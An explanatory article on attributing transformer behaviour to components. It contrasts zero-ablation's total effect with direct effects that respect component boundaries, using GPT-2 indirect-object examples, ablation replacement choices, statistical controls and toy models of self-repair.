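# Finding which component of a transformer produces a metric: zero-ablation compared with attribution that respects component boundaries

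## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these outputs in terms of the network's internal parts, and they often ask which part produced a given behaviour. A common way to find out is zero-ablation, which means setting one part's output to zero, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring how much the behaviour weakens. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls this a classic form of causal attribution. Zero-ablation is easy to run, but its results are harder to interpret because later parts receive a changed input and often partly compensate for the missing one.

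### From tokens to logits

The network first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then uses these weights to average vectors derived from those tokens. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

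Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they work on. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total its usual description: the residual stream at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and a later component has access to the work of an earlier one only through it. After the last layer, at the last position in the text, the stream is

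$$r = e + \sum_{c} o_c$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at that position. For GPT-2 small the sum runs over 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus some constants (biases) that the model adds whatever the input. The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. Each $o_c$ is a nonlinear function of what earlier components have already put into the stream, so a change to one term generally changes the later ones too.

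The final normalisation divides $r$ by a measure of its size, $\sigma$, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. The unembedding matrix holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised stream is that token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged.

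### A metric: Mary against John

To attribute a behaviour, a researcher needs a number that measures it. This metric can be any function of the logits, such as the probability of the right token or the model's prediction loss. The running example in this field comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper's main metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

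*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives a practical reason to measure the gap between two logits rather than the logit of "Mary" alone. Removing components tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and the logits inflate together. A fall in one logit then combines the effect on that token with the effect on the whole vocabulary. On GPT-2, the distortion is large enough that the measured change in the raw logit, as a share of the predicted change, is negative. Taking the gap removes any shift the two logits share, but a smaller $\sigma$ still enlarges the gap.

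The gap also has a convenient form. Let $d$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John", with the learned factors of the normalisation folded in. Then, apart from a constant due to biases,

$$m = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\langle d, e\rangle + \sum_{c}\langle d, o_c\rangle\Big)$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Every component has its own entry in this account, positive if its output pushes toward "Mary" and negative if it pushes toward "John". The one obstacle to reading the entries as separate amounts is $\sigma$, which depends on all the components at once. The usual remedy is to hold it at the value it took in the original run. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do so, and acknowledge that the decomposition is then no longer exact through the normalisation.

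### Where one component ends

All this presupposes that $o_c$ can be told apart from its neighbours, and for attention heads the usual code obscures that. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer, $a_1, a_2, \dots$, into one long vector and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block per head and showed that the product is the same as a sum:

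$$W_O\,[a_1; a_2; \dots] = \sum_h W_O^{h} a_h$$

Each head therefore has its own output, $o_h = W_O^{h} a_h$. The component boundary is the point just before this vector is added to the others in the residual stream. Setting $a_h$ to zero removes exactly $o_h$. Setting a slice of the layer's summed output to zero removes part of every head's output, and this mistake changes the results. In GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.057) between the head-by-head effects of the two procedures.

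Researchers can treat a whole layer, an MLP, an attention head, or a single neuron within an MLP as a component. Switching off one component at a time takes one run of the model per component, so the amount of computation limits how small the components can be. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

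### Two meanings of "source"

Asking which component is the source of the gap between "Mary" and "John" can mean two things. One is whether the gap would close without the component. The other is what the component itself contributes to the gap in the actual run. In everyday cases the two questions have much the same answer, which is perhaps why the word "source" covers both, but in a transformer the answers can differ.

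Chen and colleagues measure a component's contribution under the computation that the model actually performed, and they warn that a component with a large contribution may not be causally necessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) encountered the same distinction in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found that ablating one attention layer could increase a later layer's contribution. They asked whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after the ablation should count as responsible for the output. They left the question open and suggested that philosophical work on actual causation might help.

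Zero-ablation measures what happens when a component is removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop only as evidence that a component is necessary under complete removal. Researchers go wrong when they see a small drop and conclude that the component supplied little, because the experiment doesn't measure how much the component supplied.

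Oskin's counts show how the answers to these questions differ. The components were very small, single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. At the median, 53 of them carried ninety percent of a prediction, removing the top 13 was enough to change it, and 8 were enough to produce it at that position with all the other neurons and channels there set to zero. Three different procedures found these three sets, and the phrase "the components behind this prediction" could refer to any of them.

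### Total effect and direct effect

The vocabulary of causal inference makes the distinction exact. Write $m$ for the metric in the clean run, the one without any intervention, and $m(o_c \leftarrow 0)$ for the metric when component $c$ outputs zeros and everything after it runs normally. That second run is the zero-ablation. The total effect of $c$ is the drop between them:

$$\mathrm{TE}_c = m - m(o_c \leftarrow 0)$$

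For the direct effect, the researcher again sets $o_c$ to zero but also freezes every later component at the output it had in the clean run, so that none of them can react:

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = m - m(o_c \leftarrow 0,\ \text{later components frozen})$$

Both formulas subtract the altered metric from the clean one, so a positive effect means that the component was helping "Mary". (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round, and the signs in their paper need flipping.)

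With $\sigma$ frozen too, the direct effect takes a very simple form. The two runs contain the same embedding and the same output from every component except $c$, so in the subtraction all those terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = \frac{\langle d, o_c\rangle}{\sigma}$$

This is the component's own entry in the sum for $m$. McGrath and colleagues give the derivation for a single logit. A researcher can therefore read every component's direct effect, but not its total effect, off one clean run without ablating anything. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, rank heads by how much their entries change between two kinds of prompt. They expressly do not assume that these changes, individually or summed, account for the effect of an intervention, because the normalisation and the later computation can both be nonlinear.

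A head's direct and total effects can differ. Suppose the clean gap is 3.5 logits, of which one head supplies 2.0. Setting that head's output to zero while freezing everything later reduces the gap to 1.5, so the direct effect is 2.0. If the later components are allowed to run and their outputs shift by a combined 1.2 logits toward "Mary", the gap ends at 2.7 and the total effect is only 0.8. Someone who looked only at the ablation result would credit the head with less than half of what it wrote.

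A component can also matter a great deal while having a direct effect of zero, as the IOI task shows. GPT-2 small has what Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads, which register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The metric depends on the residual stream at the last word, "to", and what these heads write at "John" can reach it only through later attention heads, so that output has a direct effect of exactly zero. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads, and of some others that supply the same information, with outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. The gap fell by at least 88 percent as much as it did when they made the swap in the next heads in the chain, where inverting the position information alone took it from 3.55 to −0.99. So neither a direct effect of zero nor a total effect of zero shows that a component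 does nothing.

The meaning of "direct effect" varies between papers. Wang and colleagues measure it by replacing a head's output with its value on a different prompt, instead of with zeros. They freeze the other attention heads but recompute the MLPs and the final normalisation, so their figures are not interchangeable with $\langle d, o_c\rangle/\sigma$.

Methods that assign a model's behaviour to its internal parts are known as component attribution. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this term for techniques based on perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. "Boundary-respecting attribution" is a description rather than the name of an established method. It means attribution that credits each component with what it writes itself, and credits later reactions to the components that react. Several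 existing methods partly do this.

### What hangs on the answer

Total effect seems the right quantity for someone pruning a model, because pruning removes the component. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, masking heads one at a time and using the rise in the model's loss to guide what to cut. But a head's score measured with all the others in place may not hold when many heads are removed together, because the components that would have compensated for its loss may be removed too. The score may also not hold at another model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of ten attention heads at low precision in Pythia-410M, a small open model, using a deliberately crude setting. On an IOI metric, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but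 the model's output fell by only 0.54. They then compared models of different sizes after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The small model's output did not fall, while Pythia-12B's fell by about 0.38. A compression scheme judged by the small model's output could therefore do real harm in the large one.

Editing is a harder case, because neither effect is quite what an editor needs to know. Editors of factual knowledge have often relied on causal tracing, which garbles the subject of a sentence and checks where restoring the original activations brings back the right answer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied it to three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20. It also cites a 2023 finding that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing picks out. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion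 Language Models*, however, Park and Jo (2026) found that the layers where their edits worked best overlapped with the traced ones, though not exactly. They chose their edit layers by trying them, which seems sensible, because an edit replaces an old output with a new one, and the model's response to the new output may differ from its response to losing the old one.

A monitor watches a component in runs where nothing has been removed, so what the component supplies in those runs is the more relevant quantity. Selecting components by zero-ablation could miss one that carries the signal, because others could have carried it instead. Contribution alone can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that components in GPT-2 small's first layer receive high credit both on IOI sentences and on matched sentences in which no name repeats. A monitor watching those components would raise an alarm whether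 or not the behaviour was present.

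## Running a zero-ablation: where to cut, what to put in place, how to read the drop

A zero-ablation compares two runs of the model on the same prompts. The first is the clean run. In the second, a hook (a short function that the programmer attaches to a point in the network) overwrites one component's output as the model computes it, and all later components work from the altered residual stream. For head `h` in some layer, the procedure looks like this:

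```
m_clean = metric(model(prompts))

def hook(a):                     # a: results of all heads in the layer,
    a[positions, slice(h)] = v   #    side by side, not yet projected
    return a                     # v = 0 for a zero-ablation

attach hook to the INPUT of the layer's output projection
m_ablated = metric(model(prompts))
remove hook

drop = mean(m_clean - m_ablated) # average over prompts
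```

A head writes an output at every position in the text, and the `positions` argument determines whether the ablation overwrites all of these outputs or only the last. Overwriting only the last would make GPT-2 small's duplicate token heads appear to have no effect on the IOI task, because they contribute at the second "John", several words earlier.

For an MLP or a whole attention layer, the hook goes on the block's output, the vector added to the residual stream. In GPT-2 that output includes a bias, so zeroing a whole attention layer removes slightly more than zeroing its twelve heads together.

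### Cutting before the heads mix

An easy mistake when ablating a single head is to hook the attention block's output instead of the input to its output projection. In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads produces 64 numbers, which are stacked into a vector of 768 entries. The projection's output also has 768 entries, so zeroing a 64-entry slice runs without an error in either place. But the projection has already mixed the heads, so zeroing the first 64 entries of its output removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves the first head's contribution to the other 704 entries intact.

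Huang, in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing ablation code and measured its effect. In the test, a copying task, GPT-2 small reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang scored all 144 heads by how far the log-probability of the right word fell, once with the hook after the projection and once with the hook before it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A head's two scores differed on average by 0.067 nats (units of natural logarithm), more than twice the typical effect of a head picked at random. In DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

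A few automatic tests catch the error. Huang ran tests to check that the hook zeroes the requested head's entire slice of the projection's input, that it leaves all other entries unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output. Other current work also places the cut correctly. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces each head's slice immediately before the output projection.

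Some architectures put the boundary further along. Google's Gemma 2 models normalise the output of each attention block and each MLP before adding it to the residual stream. Such an attention block writes

$$g \odot \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_h o_h$$

where $\rho$ is the root mean square of the summed head outputs and $g$ is a learned factor for each entry. The boundary lies after this normalisation, and one head's share of what the block writes is $g \odot o_h/\rho$. Zeroing the head before the projection also changes $\rho$, which rescales every other head in the layer, and the drop then includes the effect of that rescaling. Holding $\rho$ at its clean value removes the one head alone. A whole block is simpler, because normalising a vector of zeros still gives zeros. With an average as the replacement, though, it matters whether the researcher takes the average before or after the normalisation.

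### What to put in the component's place

Zero is the simplest value to insert, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that a zero activation has no special meaning. It may also be something the model never encountered in training. McGrath and colleagues make an exception for networks trained with layer dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Zero does have a clear meaning for pruning, because zeroing a block is arithmetically the same as deleting its weights and skipping its computation (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026, *Beyond Importance*).

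The usual alternatives insert something the component might have written. Mean ablation inserts its average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts its output on another prompt, drawn at random, and averages the drops over many draws:

$$\text{mean:}\quad m - m\big(o_c \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[o_c(x')]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{resample:}\quad m - \mathbb{E}\big[m(o_c \leftarrow o_c(x'))\big]$$

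As McGrath and colleagues stress, mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects. The two would give the same result if everything after the component were linear.

The replacement also changes what the component gets credit for. If the researcher inserts a vector $r$ and freezes everything later, including $\sigma$, the direct effect becomes

$$\mathrm{DE}_c(r) = \frac{\langle d,\ o_c - r\rangle}{\sigma}$$

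so only the departure from $r$ counts. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt gets full credit under zero-ablation and none under mean or resample ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage of the alternatives. They delete the information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant, which lets a researcher isolate one task without also disabling, say, generic grammar processing. Whether it is an advantage depends on the question. Suppose the metric is the probability of "Mary" and every prompt in the set calls for a name. Mean ablation leaves in place any general push toward names that a head supplies, while zero-ablation takes it out.

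A researcher who replaces a component with its average has to choose which prompts to average over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses two sets. For tests of few-shot answering, the replacement is the head's average over 29 training tasks. For measurements of loss on web documents, it is the head's average on natural text.

### False information from the replacement

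*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the most developed argument against inserting an arbitrary value. Li and Janson argue that an ablation can hurt the model in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later components lose information about the prompt that they would have used. In spoofing, the inserted value carries information of its own. For example, an output taken from a sentence about Alice and Bob could lead later layers to process the sentence about Mary and John as if Alice were in it. The inserted value could also conflict with what the remaining components have written, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training and produce incoherent output. The drop in the metric includes both kinds of harm, but only deletion reflects what the component was supplying.

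Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, o_c \leftarrow a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output departs from it. Li and Janson generally start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can give a smaller expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

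Li and Janson tried six replacements for the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs on IOI prompts. One, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's output with the output it produces on the same sentence with different names. This disturbs little apart from the names, and Li and Janson think it may be the best of the earlier methods where it works. But someone has to design a suitable altered version of each prompt, which is hard or impossible for some tasks.

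| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average output | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average output on counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Output on the counterfactual prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

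For the median component, a better constant would have avoided almost nine tenths of the loss that zeros caused. Li and Janson attribute all of that excess to spoofing, which seems too strong for zero-ablation. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt of the task, the optimal constant is that vector, and the loss under optimal ablation is exactly zero. If zeroing the component breaks the model, it has removed a vector the model was using, even though that vector carried no information about the individual prompt.

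Optimal ablation doesn't correct for compensation either. It replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and later layers can still compensate for the change. A component with a good backup can therefore score close to zero no matter how much it writes to the residual stream.

Li and Janson sharpened causal tracing in GPT-2 XL by garbling the subject of each sentence with a fitted constant instead of the usual random noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 percent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, the average recovery was 7.0 percent with noise and 1.7 percent with the constant.

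In some experiments the choice of replacement value hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6 percent, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36.3 percent, a difference smaller than the spread between samples of the data. In other experiments the choice changes which heads rank highest. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified known backup heads better with averages than with zeros (a score of 0.753 against 0.603, where 0.5 is chance).

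### Zeroing and swapping the same component

Guo and colleagues compared removal and replacement directly, by doing both to the same component on the same prompts. Their components were the twelve attention layers and twelve MLPs of GPT-2 small, and they intervened only at the last position. For the swap, they inserted the component's output on a donor prompt, which they drew from the ten prompts most similar in their clean logit gap and in how much each layer contributed. They scored both interventions by

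$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(m - m_{\text{ablated}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

which is the average squared change in the gap between the right answer and a wrong one, relative to how much that gap varies between prompts.

One of their prompts was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, swapping this MLP had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, and it ranked first of the 24 components by swapping. By zeroing it ranked only ninth. (An appendix puts it first under zeroing too. The difference may come from the scoring: an average drop lets rises and falls in the gap cancel, while an average squared change doesn't.)

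The paper concludes that the first MLP carries content for factual recall, so swapping in the wrong content does more harm than zeroing the output. On IOI prompts, zeroing the same MLP did more harm than swapping. Swapping did the most harm there at the ninth attention layer (counting from zero), because it brought in names from the donor sentence.

Some of the difference between swapping and zeroing is arithmetic, however. A swap changes the component's output by the difference between two samples, which has twice the variance of one sample if the two are independent. In the linear approximation that Guo and colleagues use in their theory, swapping can therefore have up to twice the effect of zeroing even if false content does no special harm. A ratio of 2.31 is only a little above that limit. The ratio of 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, is much better evidence that false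 content does special harm.

Unlike zeroing, swapping also lets the researcher choose what kind of information to remove. When the donor and original prompts shared neither subject nor relation, swapping GPT-2 small's first MLP gave a score of 0.214. The score fell to 0.081 when both prompts had the same relation (for example, "is a citizen of"), but only to 0.172 when they had the same subject. The MLP's contribution at the last position therefore depended mostly on the relation. The subject mattered more for the ninth attention layer, where keeping it the same reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

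Even a genuine activation can be badly suited to the run it is put into. When the model had to continue a repeated sequence, swapping the first MLP's activation gave a score above 1, outside the range the theory allows. In one example, the correct word fell to 3,408th place. Guo and colleagues discard such results.

They also tested the rankings by keeping only two components and zeroing the other 22 at the last position. The intact model picked the right fact over the wrong one 91.2 percent of the time. This fell to 70.0 percent when they kept the two components ranked highest by swapping, and to 57.4 percent when they kept the two ranked highest by zeroing. Random pairs averaged 59.5 percent, so on this test the ranking by zeroing was no better than choosing components at random. The accuracy advantage of the ranking by swapping disappeared when they kept four or eight components.

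### What else leaves with the component

A hook or a deletion can remove more than the component's own output. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found a large error of this kind in convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. Each convolution covers a limited window, and extra blocks widen it. Some of these networks also normalise activations with a mean and spread computed over the whole sequence, which gives every position a summary of the entire input, however narrow the window.

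The extra blocks contain their own normalisation layers, so deleting a block also removes some of the layers that carry this summary. On simulated genomes, deleting the blocks from a trained network lowered its accuracy by 0.351. A network trained from the start without them lost only 0.042, because its remaining normalisation layers supplied the summary. The ablation therefore overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold on simulated genomes, and 16.1-fold on real human genomes.

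Deletion and retraining can also disagree because a retrained network adapts to the missing part. To separate the causes, Tian kept the task, architecture and data the same and changed only the normalisation. Deletion hurt performance 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as retraining when the normalisation did not compute statistics over the sequence at test time, and 9.1 to 9.8 times as much when it did. Each setting had only three training runs, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much.

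Normalisation in standard transformers uses the entries of one token at a time, so it doesn't carry information between positions and this error shouldn't arise there. However, every component affects the final $\sigma$, and the heads in a Gemma 2 layer also share $\rho$. To isolate one component, an experimenter should check what else the hook changes and hold it fixed. Retraining is not a general substitute, because it shows what a network could learn to do without the component, while the question is usually how the existing network uses it.

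### A metric with room to move

Accuracy is often the most readily available metric, but it changes only when the model's answers change. Huang reports that GPT-2 small got 0.0 percent of a set of simple additions right, so no ablation could have lowered its score. On the copying task it got 99.5 percent right. An ablation that did enough damage would lower that score, but one that did less could leave every answer unchanged.

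The log-probability of the right answer doesn't have this limitation. To measure it, the researcher feeds in the correct answer and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. The average over prompts was −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for copying. The copying figure corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.44, so the probability of the right word could fall considerably before another word became more likely.

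Log-probability also has a weakness, because it responds to the model's overall confidence. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, another way of passing information along a sequence. Removing one late attention block made the smallest classifier less accurate but raised the average probability it gave to the right class. They therefore also report the right class's rank, which stays the same when every logit grows or shrinks by a common factor. Such rescaling also can't reverse the sign of the gap between "Mary" and "John".

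### Controls for the component and for the size of the change

Zeroing each of 144 heads and ranking the drops always produces a top five, even if the differences are noise. Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose five heads on one half and measured their effect on the other. The ranking held up well, with a correlation of 0.974 between the halves. On the second half, zeroing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Four of these heads were in the first two layers and one was in the last.

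As a baseline for that figure, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and 90 percent of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets matched the chosen heads layer by layer, in case ablating heads in early layers does more damage whatever their function. Those averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

So the five heads affected copying more than other heads did. Huang then tested whether they mattered for copying in particular by measuring how much the same ablations lowered the log-probability of correct sums. The drop on copying was only 0.139 nats larger, so about two thirds of the damage appeared on addition as well. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large 7.8 percent of the time. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the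 result either way, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and random sets matched it 27 percent of the time. Removing the five heads in GPT-2 small may simply disrupt the model in general. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it, so the test can detect heads that matter particularly for copying.

Controls have also given surprising results in larger models. *Thinking Sparks!* zeroed sets of about five to ten heads in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads that had emerged with reasoning training lowered the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of thirty. Zeroing heads associated with trivia questions lowered that score and the scores on the three other benchmarks to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing any of the tested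 sets raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 percent to at least 50.0. These results make it hard to treat the small drop in the smaller model as evidence about reasoning. The evidence is stronger for the heads selected in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, because zeroing those five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 percent, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent.

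Random heads control for the choice of component, but they may write much smaller vectors than the selected ones. Ablating them would then change the residual stream less, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change as large as the one the selected heads produce. Kousar and Zia control for this with a size-matched null. Replacing an output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ adds the vector $\bar{x} - x$ to the stream. The null adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

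In the smallest MambaVision model, replacing one attention block with its average lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than for any other block. A shuffled version of the same change lowered it by 1.29 points. A standard analysis would have made this block look the most important by attributing the drop to the loss of its computation, although any change of that size would have caused such damage there. By contrast, in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer without Mamba layers, the real and shuffled changes had clearly different effects in seven of the twelve attention layers, and in five of those the real change did more harm.

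The null also needs care. Shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small, and in DeiT-Small's first layer it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore added a gentler null that flips the signs of some entries but keeps their sizes. A single shuffle can mislead. For the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer, one shuffle gave an estimate of 1.65 points for the contribution of the block's content, while the average over ten shuffles gave 0.32. The averages used as replacements also have to come from the right inputs. When Kousar and Zia tested MambaVision on larger images but kept the averages from smaller ones, a 0.23-point difference between real and shuffled changes vanished. All of these tests were on vision models with averages as the replacement. For a zero-ablation in a language model, the corresponding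 null would add a shuffled copy of $-o_c$.

### What a clean zero-ablation establishes

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (information can be read out of a component), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. The evidence for the five heads in GPT-2 small reached the third level, an intervention effect, which required a correct cut, a graded metric, fresh prompts and matched controls.

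The drop shows that, on similar prompts and with this metric, the model does about that much worse when the component writes zeros, even after every later component has reacted. It doesn't show whether the model needed the information in the component's output or only an output in the usual range. If the drop persists when the component's average output replaces the zeros, the part of the output that varies from prompt to prompt probably matters.

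A drop near zero shows that the model can manage without this one component, but the model may still depend heavily on a group that includes it. When Kousar and Zia replaced the six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model one at a time, the losses added up to about 3 percentage points of accuracy, but replacing all six at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. A small drop also doesn't show that the component wrote little, because later layers may have compensated for its loss. To find out how much they compensated, one must separately measure the component's direct effect.

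## Measuring how much later layers compensate

The compensation for an ablation is the direct effect minus the total effect. Most of the literature calls it self-repair:

$$\mathrm{Comp}_c = \mathrm{DE}_c - \mathrm{TE}_c$$

In the earlier example, where a head had a direct effect of 2.0 logits and a total effect of 0.8, the compensation was 1.2.

Measuring it takes two runs. In the clean run, the researcher records the metric $m$, the normalisation factor $\sigma$ and every component's own entry in the metric, $a_k = \langle d, o_k\rangle/\sigma$. In the ablated run, the researcher records the metric again, along with the new entries $a_k'$, still divided by the clean $\sigma$. The compensation then splits up by component:

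$$\mathrm{Comp}_c = \sum_{k \text{ after } c} (a_k' - a_k) + N$$

The last term, $N$, is the change due to the final normalisation, because the ablated run divides by a different $\sigma$. Gupta and colleagues use this identity for groups of heads, and in GPT-2 XL its two sides agree to within 0.004 logits. Its terms also show which components reacted to the ablation, and in which direction.

Both effects must use the same replacement value. Suppose a researcher reads the direct effect off the clean run, which amounts to replacing the component's output with zero, but inserts the component's average output $r$ in the ablated run. The difference then contains an extra term, $\langle d, r\rangle/\sigma$, unrelated to later layers. This term can be large if every prompt has the same right answer, because the average output may point strongly toward that answer.

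### Two small models

One ablation isn't enough to tell what the later layers are doing, as two toy models with the same clean metric and the same direct effect show. In both models, component A writes 4 units toward the right answer, and a later component B can respond to A.

In the first model, B cancels part of A's output by writing −0.75 times whatever A writes. A writes 4, B writes −3, and the rest of the network writes 4, so the clean metric is 5. If the researcher zeroes A and freezes B at −3, the metric falls to 1, so the direct effect is 4. If B is free to respond, it writes 0 and the metric falls only to 4. The total effect is then 1, and the compensation is 4 − 1 = 3.

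In the second model, B is a backup that writes 4 if A's output is below 1 and nothing otherwise. The rest of the network writes 1, and the clean metric is again 5. Zeroing A with B frozen at 0 lowers the metric to 1, so the direct effect is again 4. When B is not frozen, zeroing A switches B on and the metric stays at 5. The total effect is therefore 0 and the compensation is 4.

| Intervention | Metric with the counterweight | Metric with the switching backup |
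|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Zero A, freeze B | 1 | 1 |
| Zero A | 4 | 5 |
| Halve A | 4.5 | 3 |
| Zero B | 8 | 5 |
| Zero A and B | 4 | 1 |

Both models compensate for most or all of the loss of A, but for different reasons. The counterweight was already subtracting 3 in the clean run and stopped when A was ablated, while the backup was idle until then. Halving A's output distinguishes the two. With the counterweight, this produces half of the total effect, and the compensation is still three quarters of what A lost. With the backup, half of A's output is enough to keep B off, so the compensation is zero and the metric falls by the full 2 units, which is more than it falls when A is removed entirely.

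Reducing A from 4 to 0 in small steps shows the contrast more clearly. In the counterweight model, the metric falls linearly from 5 to 4. In the backup model, it falls from 5 to 2 as A drops to 1, jumps to almost 6 just below 1, and then falls to 5 as A reaches 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, build a method on this. They argue that deleting a component tests only a single point, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. They instead used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute asserted. They moved a component's activation in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the other, and measured how later components' contributions to the model's verdict changed. Lines fitted to three of these steps predicted two intermediate steps with a median error of 9 percent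 of each component's range. A component with a sharp threshold would usually fail this test. On their scale, zero-ablation falls at a different point for every prompt, because zero has no fixed relation to the two values.

McGrath and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction with two toy functions in which ablating an earlier component leaves the output unchanged. In the first, which they call erasure, a later component cancels whatever the earlier one writes, so the output is zero with or without the ablation. In the second, a later component writes nothing until the earlier one is ablated, then supplies exactly what is missing. The counterweight above is a partial version of erasure.

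### When both effects are zero

A component can also have a total effect of zero because there was nothing to compensate for. In the simplest case, the component writes nothing in the metric's direction and no later component uses its output, so the direct effect, the total effect and the compensation are all zero.

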